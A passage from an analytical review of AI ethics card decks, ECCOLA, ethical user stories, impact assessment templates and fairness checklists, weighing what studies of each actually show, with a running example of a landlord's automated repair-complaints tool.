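Elsayed-Ali and colleagues also conclude that the tool reduced power gaps during the session, because it matched people to questions and kept senior staff from always starting or steering the discussion. They saw this most clearly in the first workshop, which mixed interns with senior employees. One participant there said the game made it "possible for everyone to talk".

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The first version of the tool picked names at random, and the team did get repeats. If it drew eight names for its eight cards, the chance that all seven people got a turn was only about 2%. Others could answer after the chosen player, so people may have spoken more freely because the session felt like a game. Another participant in that workshop contrasted the cards with the team's usual online whiteboard, where some colleagues can't contribute because they don't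 know how to write comments or move items. That barrier has more to do with software than with rank. Later versions went through the players in order, which guarantees everyone a turn, but the fourth workshop consisted of three veterans with at least 23 years' experience each.

Participants found the sessions comfortable, and some felt they had more of a voice, but the study cannot show how much of this came from the cards. It had no group that discussed its work without them, and it does not report how long each person spoke. The researchers had built the tool themselves, and the participants were volunteers or people who were easy to recruit. Giving an intern a turn to speak also does not protect them from a manager who later holds the answer against them.

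Time was also a problem. The teams discussed 40 cards in 225 minutes, or about one every five and a half minutes. At that pace, the full deck would take almost ten hours. Because the deck starts with general questions, the teams did not reach the later ones on inclusion, history and power. Elsayed-Ali and colleagues list some of these later questions, including one about communities that have historically not engaged with the technology. The order makes the deck easier to start, but a team with only an hour would not get past the easier, general questions.

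### Setting values against harms

In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) built on the Envisioning Cards but wanted designers to confront conflicts between values. Their toolkit includes a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast or generate, and 24 Value–Harm Cards. Fourteen cards cover values a design should enable, such as creativity support, and ten cover values it should safeguard. A designer can put two cards on the axes of a blank chart, the Value–Tension Map, and place product ideas between them.

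The researchers first surveyed 30 designers and design researchers with AI experience, who watched two walkthrough videos and rated what they saw on seven-point scales. The cards averaged 6.57 for clarity and 5.87 for usefulness. The toolkit as a whole averaged 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely people were to adopt it. Twenty-six respondents were reluctant to leave their usual design software for a separate website, and 21 complained about the sliders for scoring each value. One asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers then removed the sliders, moved the toolkit into FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use, and added the Value–Tension Map. Because the survey measured impressions of a video, it is better evidence of the toolkit's usability than of how the cards affect a design.

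The second phase came closer to that. Twelve designers each spent about 45 minutes on an AI concept for either students' well-being or community life in cities. They talked through their reasoning as if to a new colleague and then gave an interview. One designer had sketched a feature that would suggest breaks automatically when it detected stress. The designer saw the autonomy card beside the creativity support card, realised that the feature took the choice away from the student, and restructured the concept. Another had given every resident a personalised neighbourhood feed, then wondered whether people who see different neighbourhoods are really living together. That designer kept the personal feed and added a shared one that no algorithm sorts.

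This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating because the researchers could watch concepts change. Eleven of the twelve designers came up with specific features for their values only after using the cards. But they were responding to a brief with no client or deadline. Nobody did the same task without the toolkit, and designers usually revise an idea anyway if they spend 45 minutes on it. The designers also worked one at a time, so the researchers couldn't observe how the cards affect a team's discussion.

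Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also report that designers who encountered harm cards in the first ten minutes made more substantive revisions than those who encountered them later, averaging 3.26 against 1.84. They take this as a sign that timing matters, and it may well, but the early group also had more time left to revise. The designers could also use the materials in any order, so those who turned to harms first may have been more willing to change their minds. The averages are odd too, since whole-number counts from twelve or fewer people cannot average 3.26 or 1.84. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is unreliable.

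### Whose values are on the cards

The designers of a deck decide what goes on its cards. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues drew their first list of values from value sensitive design's standard set, writing on AI ethics and classifications of harm, then settled the selection in discussions with researchers, design practitioners and an expert in human-centred AI design. Judgment Call uses six principles that Microsoft chose for itself. Urquhart and Craigon acknowledge that Moral-IT reflects their own training, mainly in computing, technology law and the social study of technology. A team that uses any of these decks may feel it has considered everyone's values when it has considered only those that professionals like its own members thought of.

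Critics raised this problem with value sensitive design before most of these decks existed. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Shehan Poole and Susan Wyche argued that ready-made classifications of values can make it harder to discover what matters to the people concerned. They recommended methods that draw out how people in a particular place express their values, and gave three case studies. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Alan Borning and Michael Muller asked practitioners to moderate their claims about universal values and to put their lists of values in context. They also wanted publications to give participants more of a voice and to make the researchers' own voice clearer.

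For the complaints tool, the team may have a good discussion of cards such as privacy, autonomy and trust and still miss what tenants care about most. That may be not having to describe the same leak to four people, or being able to complain without the landlord holding it against them when the lease comes up for renewal. An employee could fit both concerns under "trust", but only after somebody had mentioned them.

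Defenders of cards can reply that a deck starts a discussion and doesn't have to settle it. The Tarot Cards of Tech deck names hardly any values, and its card The Forgotten includes a question about whose perspective is missing from product development. Other decks have blank cards. The Envisioning Cards include one for making a new card in any suit, or a new suit, and Urquhart and Craigon suggest that if an issue keeps coming up, the deck may need a card for it. The latest Responsible and Inclusive Cards let players rewrite the questions. *Review Break*, a game adapted from Judgment Call, adds principles from European policy to the value cards and includes blank cards for stakeholders.

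The reply shows that the lists are not fixed, but it gives less reason to think anyone will change them during a session. The second edition of the Envisioning Cards has one blank card among its 42, so a team that draws five at random has about a 12% chance of seeing it. Players who draw it still need to know what is missing, after half an hour of thinking in the deck's terms. Elsayed-Ali and colleagues tested their version with rewritable questions only in individual sessions with two people, mainly to check its accessibility, and don't report that either wrote a new question. *Review Break* is an adapted deck, but an organised project made the changes in advance, drawing on European Union policy. Farmers who disagree with the values on its cards would have to make another deck.

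The licence for the Envisioning Cards forbids distributing altered versions. A tenants' association could rewrite half the deck for its own meetings, but would need permission to share the result with another association.

A blank card also helps only the people in the session, who are usually staff, as in consequence scanning. Microsoft acknowledges that Judgment Call does not replace user research and that lived experience influences what people can imagine. Its toolkit therefore includes a separate method, Community Jury, in which people affected by a product meet its makers under a neutral moderator for at least an hour and a half. Value sensitive design also has methods for asking people directly. Friedman (2017) surveys fourteen of its methods, including interviews, fieldwork and the Envisioning Cards.

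The easiest improvement for a landlord would be to pay a few tenants to fill in blank cards before the team opens its deck, then shuffle those cards in with the rest. The team would draw some of the tenants' concerns by chance, in the tenants' own words. This would not give the tenants any say over what the company builds, but the staff would no longer have to guess what to write on the blanks.

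## Ethics cards built into a work procedure

After discussing an ethics card, a team still has to decide what to do about it. Most decks leave that to the team, but Moral-IT and ECCOLA come with a procedure. Moral-IT players fill in a board during one long session, while teams that use ECCOLA choose cards for every sprint and write down what they did about them. A procedure makes it harder to end a discussion without a decision, but people can also complete the paperwork without thinking very hard.

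### The Moral-IT board

Urquhart and Craigon modelled Moral-IT on ordinary playing cards, partly to limit themselves to 52 cards. The four suits are security, ethics, privacy and law. Most cards pair a principle with a question about "your technology", worded with the aim of making players explain themselves before they dismiss the principle. The aces are more unusual, and one begins, "What's the most embarrassing thing about your technology?"

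The board turns the pack into a short impact assessment. Urquhart and Craigon took ideas from existing assessments, but worried that full ones demand too much time from small companies and from people with little motivation to begin with. Players fill in the board in this order:

1. They describe the technology, real or hypothetical, on a sticky note.
2. They agree on one overall ethical risk and write it on a second note.
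3. They choose about five cards that they associate most closely with that risk.
4. They rank these cards from least to most important, lay them in a row and add notes explaining the choice.
5. Below each risk they place a safeguard, which can be another card or a note of their own, and explain that too.
6. In the last row they write what might get in the way of the safeguards, such as a legal, technical or organisational barrier.

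The same card can represent a risk for one group and a safeguard for another. If the makers of the tenants' complaints tool worry that nobody will trust it, they might put the Trustworthiness card in the risk row and the Meaningful Transparency card below it.

The row for obstacles is the most useful part of the design. The complaints team could choose "a person checks every refusal" as a safeguard and then have to record as an obstacle that the company bought the tool to avoid paying that person. It is better to have this in writing before anyone promises the check to tenants. But the board, unlike consequence scanning, has no place for an owner or a deadline, so a group can fill every row and still leave nobody responsible for the safeguard. The board also has no row for concluding that the company shouldn't build the technology at all.

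### A board about car insurance

Urquhart and Craigon tested the cards and board with 20 people in five groups, in sessions that averaged two and a half hours. Four groups were academics working on technology such as a device for storing personal memories and an app for campus buses. The fifth had four people from the software, finance and human resources industries. They considered insurance whose price depends on the customer's behaviour, and mostly discussed cars.

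| Part of the board | What the industry group put there |
|---|---|
| Technology | Insurance priced by each customer's behaviour |
| Main risk | Discrimination and limits on autonomy |
| Risk cards, in ranked order | Overt Bias and Prejudice; Autonomy and Agency; User Empowerment and Negotiability; Privacy in Public; Location Privacy |
| Safeguard cards | Meaningful Transparency; Duty of Care; Consumer Protection; Taking Responsibilities; Limited Data Collection |
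| Obstacle cards | Resilience and Low Redundancy; Precautionary Principle |

The group first shuffled the pack and dealt it out. Each player then separated the relevant cards from the irrelevant ones, which Urquhart and Craigon call ethical sorting. Dividing the pack made its 52 principles less intimidating, because each player had to consider only about thirteen.

The players still had too many cards, so they compared similar ones in pairs and kept the better of each pair. Urquhart and Craigon call this ethical replacement. One player offered Data Security, thinking of the movements and locations the insurer would collect. Another had Location Privacy, and the first player agreed that it was more specific. A third then imagined a family sharing one policy, where one member sees the record and asks another what they were doing in a particular area. The group had quickly moved from a general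 worry about data to a situation a designer could address.

The group used the same method to rank the cards. Autonomy was at the top at first. One player explained that autonomy concerns what customers decide, while bias concerns what the company decides for them. Another player then argued that bias was worse. The others gave way, and one said she had "trumped" them.

Some groups found it hard to discard any cards, since nearly every one applied to their technology. They grouped related cards instead, which Urquhart and Craigon call ethical clustering. The two people with the bus app arranged nine cards in four clusters, one of which joined Liability, Criminality and Duty of Care. Clustering shows how problems are connected, but it also lets a group avoid the choice the board is meant to force. A group working on a camera system chose about fifteen risk cards in two clusters and only one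 safeguard card. Groups could also write safeguards on notes, so a count of cards may understate the safeguards they proposed.

The camera group did discuss its safeguard at length. It wanted to show people what the system stored, and considered images such as a container filling with liquid or a memory stick that swells as it fills up. Members then wondered whether these were "parlour tricks", because data doesn't behave like a liquid and the picture might mislead the people it was meant to inform. They didn't settle the question, which would have taken more than an afternoon, but the cards had helped them find a real design problem.

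Each session ended with a discussion that included how the cards might affect participants' later work. One veteran developer complained that teams usually apply such things after the fact, and imagined bringing out the cards before starting on a system: "I can just see how great it is." Urquhart and Craigon report no later visit to see whether any group changed its technology. They gave participants questionnaires before and after the workshops, but their analysis concentrates on the conversations. The industry group pointed out that a company that pays for safeguards has to compete with less scrupulous companies that don't, which is one reason good intentions might not last.

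### ECCOLA's cycle of cards

ECCOLA, from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, spreads the work over the whole project. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020) presented an early version in *ECCOLA*. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021) described the seventh version and its trials in a longer article with the same short title.

The deck has 21 cards in eight themes. Six cards cover transparency, three cover safety and security, and three cover accountability. Fairness, data, agency and oversight, and wellbeing have two each, and the remaining card is for analysing stakeholders. The cards draw mainly on the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI and on those of the IEEE, an engineers' association.

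Every card gives a motivation, a section on what to do and a practical example, with blank space beside the text for notes. On the Communication card, the motivation is that openness can create trust. The section on what to do has eight questions, including whether users know they are dealing with an AI system and how the team uses their feedback. The example contrasts a product that clearly explains what data it collects with a phone app that simply demands access to the camera and storage. Eight questions would probably have been too many for the tester who skipped a Responsible and Inclusive card because it had two, but an ECCOLA team has a whole sprint to work through the card.

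The team follows three steps in each sprint: prepare, review and evaluate. Suppose the complaints team is about to add automatic refusals. To prepare, it picks the cards Communication and Ability to Redress, and notes briefly why it left out Environmental Impact. During the sprint, members keep the chosen cards at hand and write on them what they discussed and did, for example that every refusal now includes the name of someone to ring. At the end, they check whether they took the planned actions, revise their selection of cards and start again.

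Vakkuri and colleagues also recommend sorting the deck before development begins into piles for planning, development and, if needed, the end of the project. They advise everyone who will use the cards to read them all first and then help sort them.

A one-off workshop can miss a product's most harmful feature, because the team may add it six months later. Using ethics cards throughout development solves this problem, but it is repetitive. In one trial, developers used an average of six cards per round. With one round per two-week sprint, that would come to about 150 cards a year, and the developers' notes might get shorter over time.

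### What the trials found

Before making ECCOLA, the researchers asked five student teams to use RESOLVEDD, a decision procedure from business ethics. Vakkuri and colleagues report that compulsory use led the students to discuss ethics and record their decisions in writing, but that their commitment quickly vanished once the procedure was optional. The researchers then built ECCOLA, their own deck of cards, and revised it after each trial.

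| Period | Users | Setting | Main changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 27 student teams | Course on autonomous shipping, with three versions of the deck | Simpler language, instructions, and a free choice of cards |
| Mid-2019 | Two developers | Blockchain project, with an adapted deck | Space for notes, more context, more on stakeholders |
| Late 2019 | Eight researchers | Workshop on a farming drone and a system for filtering immigration applications | Colour-coded themes and better examples |
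| 2020 | More than ten researchers and the first companies | Workshops, including one on monitoring the spread of Covid-19 | Clearer layout and wording |
| 2021 | Three companies | Their own projects | Trial still running at publication |

The student trial was the largest, with 27 teams. The teams developed ideas for autonomous shipping and wrote on the cards as they used them. The researchers read these notes and gathered feedback from weekly meetings with the teams' mentors. According to Vakkuri and colleagues, the notes showed that teams had analysed ethical issues and changed their ideas as a result. This is an effect on design as well as awareness, which few trials of card decks can show. However, the students only had to refine an idea, not build a working product. Every team had the deck, so the trial cannot show how many would have made the same changes without it.

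Early versions of ECCOLA prescribed a fixed process that the team repeated from start to finish. The students found it too heavy and used individual cards as they saw fit, despite the instructions. The researchers therefore redesigned it so that teams could choose which cards to use.

The notes also showed which cards the students avoided. Vakkuri and colleagues reported in the 2021 article that, on average, 53% of the teams used the cards about AI ethics principles, while 75% used the others. Cards about handling data or the project as a whole were popular, and those on accountability were among the least used. If this carries over to companies, teams that choose their own cards will tend to pick subjects they already understand. The researchers have since rewritten the cards, which may have reduced the difference.

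The later trials provide more evidence of usability than of effectiveness. The two blockchain developers combined the cards with Scrum and gave positive feedback. The three companies, which all consider their work agile, said in meetings that ECCOLA fitted their existing methods. When the 2021 article appeared, the researchers had not yet formally interviewed the companies or collected their annotated cards. Vakkuri and colleagues therefore claim only that ECCOLA raises awareness and documents how a team made its decisions.

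There seems to be no published trial of ECCOLA itself from 2025 or 2026. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a related deck, the RE4AI Ethical Guide, which has 26 interactive cards covering eleven principles. In a survey, 40 computing students found it practical and effective for raising ethical awareness. This is further favourable opinion from students, but it provides little evidence about use in companies.

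### From cards to ethical user stories

A note on a card can still have no effect if it never reaches the backlog. The Jyväskylä researchers therefore began turning such notes into user stories, the short requirements that many agile teams already write. A user story follows the pattern "As a [user], I want [capability], so that [benefit]" and has acceptance criteria that show when the work is done. An ethical user story states an ethical requirement in this form. The complaints team might write, "As a tenant whose repair was refused, I want to know why, so that I can challenge the decision." The acceptance criterion could be that every refusal includes a reason and a telephone number that staff answer.

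*Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (Halme, Agbese and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of this in SMARTER, a project on digital port terminals with ten industrial partners and five research institutes. It covers passenger flow, the part of the project about getting travellers and their cars through the terminal and onto a ship. The people responsible for that part chose the themes, and the workshop used five ECCOLA cards: Traceability, Privacy and Data, System Security, System Safety and Auditability. Project partners met online for up to two hours, spent about ten minutes on each card and put notes on a whiteboard.

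Eight people, mostly doctoral students, then wrote the stories. Half of them had never worked in software development. They produced 125 stories from 193 notes and found the remaining notes too vague to use, some of them only a word long.

One participant wrote that customers should know why the port was processing their car and what information it used. The writers turned this into a user story about a passenger who wants to know what the port records about the car and its owner. Its acceptance criterion is that passengers get an explanation before they enter the port, for example when they book. Developers could build and test this much more easily than a general requirement for "transparency".

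But the same procedure, using the Traceability card, produced a story in which a security officer wants an AI system to find a passenger's face after a call from the police. Its acceptance criterion describes searching the terminal's video surveillance with a photo of a person or a number plate, and sets no limit on who may search or why. In AI ethics, traceability usually means being able to work out how a system reached a result, but in this story it means tracing people. The full list also contains stories that protect privacy, but a developer who took this one from the backlog would be building face recognition as an ethics requirement.

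Somebody who knows the port and the law should therefore check the stories before they enter the backlog. One of the writers similarly said that validation belonged to the project's industrial or institutional partners. Halme and colleagues regard the exercise as a proof of concept. It shows that people can turn workshop notes into requirements, but the paper does not report that the partners built any of them.

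A larger study, *Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024), examined 689 user stories over three rounds in student and industry settings. The researchers favour the format because developers already know it. The research questions were what ethical user stories are and which features define them. They did not cover whether developers finish the work that the stories describe.

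Researchers have recently tried to automate the writing of requirements. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* describes finding ethical requirements by hand as a costly bottleneck. In *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (2025), researchers used language models to write 3,000 user stories from research abstracts about AI systems. They analysed 1,260 stories from 42 abstracts and found that the stories represented a varied set of stakeholders.

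If a company only wants a list of stories, a model that can write thirty from one abstract removes the bottleneck. But an engineer who has never considered what a refusal means to a tenant learns nothing from a list without a discussion. The team would probably do better to write their own stories first and then use the model to look for stakeholders they missed.

### Gaps in the deck

A team that follows ECCOLA's 21 cards can miss issues the cards don't cover. In *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems*, Agbese, Alanen and colleagues (2021), several of whom helped develop ECCOLA, checked each card for three kinds of governance. Corporate governance concerns supervision and accountability within the organisation, data governance concerns matters such as data quality, and information governance concerns how the organisation manages its records and other information.

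The analysis found corporate governance in all 21 cards and identified information governance as the main gap. But information governance appeared in 11 cards, only one fewer than data governance, which appeared in 12. The analysis also recorded only whether a card covered a practice, not how well.

The gap could still matter for cards such as Ability to Redress, which doesn't include information governance. A team could follow that card carefully and give tenants a way to appeal, but never decide how long to keep the original complaints. A tenant who appealed after the company had deleted the complaint would have little evidence to support the appeal.

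Agbese and colleagues suggest that ECCOLA's developers could add data and information governance to every card. In a follow-up, *Governance in Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems*, Agbese, Alanen and colleagues (2023) extended ECCOLA with a published set of record-keeping principles. Adding a missing question to the Ability to Redress card seems sensible. But if every card has to cover every kind of governance, the cards will get longer and more alike, and students already found the early ones hard to read.

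### When a procedure becomes a checklist

Moral-IT and ECCOLA both fix the steps but let the team choose the cards, unlike a compliance checklist, which also fixes the items. They are still similar enough to a checklist to be a concern, because some of the questions that Moral-IT players read aloud, such as whether the technology keeps secrets, could be added to one unchanged.

Urquhart and Craigon wanted to avoid an "absolute checklist", mainly because a team could follow one and then treat its design as approved. Players can reject or replace a question, and no combination of cards counts as approval.

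Three workshop groups also interpreted the Privacy in Public card differently. One thought of families who appear in other people's photographs, another of an insurer misusing data about where people drive, and a third of an embarrassing digital gift opened in front of strangers. The card worked well for starting a discussion, though an auditor would call an item with so many readings badly written.

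ECCOLA is the harder case because the team leaves a written record. Vakkuri and colleagues say this "paper trail" provides a way to evaluate the system's trustworthiness. But once a manager or auditor uses the notes this way, the team has a reason to write what will look good. An entry such as "Discussed refusals, accepted the risk" is complete, but it doesn't show whether the discussion lasted an hour or ten seconds.

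If the complaints team sets aside the accountability cards for eight sprints in a row, people outside the team can find out only from the record. The student trial suggests that teams may well avoid such cards when they can choose. Letting teams choose their cards keeps ECCOLA from being a checklist, but it also lets them skip the subjects they find difficult. The record at least makes the skipping visible, which seems worth some defensive writing, as long as nobody treats a complete record as proof that the product is harmless.

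Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues (2021), in *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA*, come close to treating it that way. In their proposed extension, each stakeholder distributes 21 tokens among the cards to set priorities. Near the end, everyone scores from 1 to 5 how well the team has covered each card. A chart shows cards with an average of 4 or more in green, those below 4 but at least 3 in yellow, and those below 3 in red. After discussing the chart, the stakeholders decide whether the product is "sufficiently ethical" or needs more work.

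The proposal's advantages are that it brings in people from outside the development team and that the chart shows where they disagreed about priorities. But Antikainen and colleagues had not tested it, and they acknowledge that nobody can set a benchmark for what counts as ethical enough.

The averages can also hide the score of the person who matters most. Suppose four employees and a tenants' representative score the Ability to Redress card for the complaints tool. The employees each give it 5, and the representative, who has tried to appeal a refusal without success, gives it 1. The average is 4.2, so the card turns green. The chart's measure of agreement wouldn't reveal the low score either, because it uses the tokens and not these scores. The stakeholders might still raise the problem in the discussion afterward, but a director who saw only the chart would think that appeals were working.

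## How compliance checklists and impact assessments differ

The same wording can appear on an ethics card and on a compliance checklist, as with some of the Moral-IT questions, so it is hard to tell from the wording which of the two a team is using. It helps more to know who wrote the items, whether the team has to answer them, who reads the answers, and what happens after a bad answer.

| | Anticipatory exercise | Compliance checklist | Impact assessment |
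|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the items? | Outsiders write the prompts and the team writes the consequences | A company, standards body or legislature | Someone else writes the headings and the team fills them in |
| Is an answer compulsory? | Usually not | Yes | Usually, if a company rule or law applies |
| Who reads it? | Mostly the team | Whoever checks compliance | A reviewer |
| What follows a bad answer? | Whatever the team decides | The team fixes the problem, gets an exception or stops | The reviewer can request changes or withhold approval |

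How people answer depends most on what happens after a bad answer. In a consequence scan, an engineer who admits that the complaints tool will wrongly refuse repairs adds a line to the team's log, and perhaps a task. If the same admission on a form delays the launch by three weeks, the team has a reason to decide that the refusals are probably fine. But the form can also stop the launch, which the log can't. A company that wants both frank answers and the power to act on them by stopping a launch has to accept a little less of each.

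### An item from Microsoft's template

Microsoft (2022) published the template for its Responsible AI Impact Assessment, which its product teams fill in for each AI system. In item 3.6, the team writes yes or no beside three "Sensitive Use triggers": a consequential effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, a risk of significant physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. Life opportunities include housing and the terms on which people get it, so a Microsoft team that built the tenants' complaints tool would probably have to write "yes" beside the first trigger, since the tool can refuse a repair.

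Microsoft wrote this item for all its teams, and the impact assessment is compulsory for every AI system. The team names its reviewers on the first page, and they sign at the end. A team that answers yes to the item must report the system to a central office under the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes the next steps in a case about face recognition. An employee called a Responsible AI Champ gathered the facts with the central office and looked for guidance in similar cases. When there is no such guidance, or a case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a specialist working group.

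Item 3.5, just above the triggers, is very different because it has no list of permitted answers. The team describes how people could misuse the system, deliberately or not, how this could harm each stakeholder, and whether the consequences would differ for marginalised groups. The complaints team might write that a manager could search the records for tenants who complain a lot and decline to renew their leases. The item would work well on an ethics card.

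The same document contains both a checklist item and an anticipatory prompt, and the checklist item is easier for Microsoft to enforce. A reviewer who knows that the tool refuses repairs can see that "no" is the wrong answer to the trigger about life opportunities. A superficial answer about misuse is harder to catch. Microsoft tells teams to discuss unmitigated harms with potential reviewers, but the minimum check is that the product manager verifies the assessment is complete. A team could complete item 3.5, the question about misuse, by writing "Tenants may submit false complaints" without mentioning the property manager.

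Like ECCOLA, the template is meant for repeated use. Teams must review their assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage.

### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a study with 48 people who would have to use a fairness checklist. They came from 12 technology companies and worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. The researchers began with 14 interviews, in which they showed participants a surgical checklist as an example. Meanwhile, two of the researchers drafted an AI fairness checklist with colleagues.

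The researchers then held 27 workshops of 90 minutes each, in two rounds. Participants put notes beside items they wanted to change, and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or difficult for their teams. In the second round they also discussed storyboards in which a company introduced the checklist well or badly. The researchers revised the checklist after each round. The checklist follows a system through six stages, from the first idea to changes after launch.

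Participants said that fairness work mostly depended on individuals who happened to care about it. One called themselves an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the company had no checkpoint where anyone was expected to speak up. Another said that even a group of people who all care will drop the work if it isn't an official process, because they always have more tasks than time. Participants hoped a checklist would make the work official. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, and one wanted everyone to be able to press such a button without being labelled a troublemaker.

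Participants wanted the checklist to fit the pauses their teams already took, include worked examples and let them adapt the items. Some items looked difficult to carry out however they were worded. Most participants thought they lacked the resources or methods to consult a wide range of affected people. Their teams often monitored speed, revenue and user numbers after launch, but not fairness.

Participants mainly feared that a checklist would make fairness look like something a team could finish. One remembered colleagues who ticked every box on a security checklist and wrongly thought they were safe. Another warned that teams would game any item about whether they had reached a certain number. A third said product managers were often rewarded for appearing to have done the right thing.

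Madaio and colleagues left numerical thresholds out of their checklist and used verbs such as "scrutinize". In one item, the team scrutinizes its vision of the system for harms to different groups and for trade-offs between harms and benefits. Unless a company makes the checklist compulsory, nobody has to complete it, no outside reviewer reads it, and nothing happens after a poor answer. Although it is called a checklist, it is closer to a deck of ethics cards than to Microsoft's yes-or-no triggers.

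This makes it a rather weak red button. Nobody can fail an item that only requires scrutiny, so an engineer who thinks the team did it badly has little basis for objecting. A stricter item, such as "every refusal gives a reason the tenant can understand", would provide a clear basis. But it would also encourage the gaming that participants feared, such as adding the same vague explanation to the foot of each letter.

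The study shows what practitioners hoped and feared, but it did not test whether the finished checklist changes a product; the researchers planned pilot studies after it. They recruited participants for this study mainly through online posts, mailing lists and contacts, so people already interested in fairness may well have been more likely to join.

### Who adapts the list, and who decides

Teams using a general checklist have to work out what its items mean for their product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied this work with 13 practitioners from seven organisations in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024). In interviews of about an hour, participants described a recent project, adapted the 2020 checklist while thinking aloud, and drew storyboards of how the process would work in their team. Only four had used an AI ethics or fairness checklist before, including three who had used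 this one, so much of the evidence is about what participants expected to do.

Participants planned to work with their colleagues to keep, change or remove checklist items. A team in healthcare would add rules on patient privacy. Another participant wanted to put the fairness items into an existing privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews. This could get the items answered, but the review might then cover only the aspects of fairness that a privacy reviewer knows how to check.

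Turning items into tasks was harder. One participant loved an item about who would gain or lose power through the system, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it. With the complaints tool, the company might gain power over tenants who can't get past the automatic refusal. A product manager could turn that into a task to add an appeal route, but somebody would first have to work out how the tool shifts power, which the item doesn't explain.

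Participants thought that adapting the list would itself be useful, because arguing over which items to keep would make colleagues more aware of possible harms and give them a shared vocabulary for later. Teams miss this discussion if head office gives them a finished list. But a team that can delete items may drop the awkward ones, much as the students avoided ECCOLA's accountability cards.

Most participants expected the product manager to adapt the checklist, but they didn't know who should judge whether the team had completed an item properly, or who could stop the project if a fairness test went badly. One wanted an adviser with authority to review the answers. Another worried that the checklist would become "busywork" if a compliance officer required it for every project, and preferred data scientists to use it to force a conversation with those in charge. That participant admitted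 that the checklist helps only if people engage in good faith.

It is hard to give a data scientist's concern some force and also get candid answers from colleagues. If an adviser can block a launch, the concern has some force, but colleagues have a reason to write whatever will satisfy the adviser. If the data scientist can only start a conversation, colleagues have less reason to pretend, but the manager can listen and launch anyway.

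### Whether a list closes the discussion

A list can mislead even a conscientious team, because people may assume that whatever it omits doesn't matter. Scholars of organisations call this discursive closure. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen discussed this problem in corporate sustainability standards in *License to Critique* (2017). A standard is meant to get people talking about sustainability, but once a company meets it, employees may treat the subject as settled. The three scholars recommended that managers invite employees to criticise the standards they work under.

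Suppose the complaints team's checklist covers privacy, accuracy and plain language. An engineer points out that once staff stop reading the letters, nobody will notice that six flats in one block all have damp. The team might discuss this if it had no checklist, but with every item completed, the product manager can reply that the tool has passed, and the engineer then seems to be inventing requirements a week before launch.

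A counterargument is that checklists protect people who raise the issues listed on them. Participants in the 2020 study had seen this with accessibility. One said that teams used to launch products with accessibility problems, but after their company introduced a checklist, even one person could delay a launch by asking for a review. Madaio and colleagues also cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen, after hospitals introduced surgical checklists.

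Both arguments can be right, because a list makes it easier to object about plain language and may also make it harder to object about damp. Whether the list is worthwhile depends on how often someone would have raised the damp problem without it and been heard. In a team whose manager dislikes all objections, the list probably does little harm and protects some objections.

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on both sides, although the study was of software rather than lists of questions. A fairness toolkit is a package of code that calculates measures of fairness, such as whether a model makes more errors for one group than another, and offers methods for reducing the differences. The researchers interviewed 30 people who work with machine learning. Twenty already knew one of two toolkits, FairLearn or AIF360, and worked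 through a task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The other ten did this task without a toolkit, had a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task of predicting how much medical care people would use.

Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not think about fairness in their models' results on their own. Afterwards, they discussed unfair outputs and how to reduce them. But six of the newcomers, four of the nine people with moderate experience and two of the eleven most experienced trusted the toolkit too readily. They ran every available measure without considering what it meant, and declared the model satisfactory if certain numbers came out right.

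Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits helped or hindered people's thinking about harms outside the toolkits' scope, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all. This counts somewhat against discursive closure. The toolkits directed attention to what they measured, and some users then stopped thinking about what the measures meant, but the researchers did not see them become less aware of other harms. The study interviewed ten newcomers once each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also could not show what happens when a manager uses a good score to end an argument.

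Conversation seemed to help participants more than code did. All ten participants who had learned about fairness by talking with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to fit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly through code looked at every measure without considering its meaning. Some newcomers also said that the interviewers' questions had changed their views more than the toolkit had. Those questions served roughly the same purpose as a good ethics card, so the newcomers' improvement was not all due to the software.

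### Two results from surgery

The evidence about checklists is much better in surgery than in software development, because hospitals record deaths. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients from before the introduction of a 19-item checklist with 3,955 from afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world. The items included confirming the patient's identity and checking whether antibiotics had been given in time. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

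Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each introduced a checklist. Together, the hospitals performed more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, changes too small to distinguish from chance.

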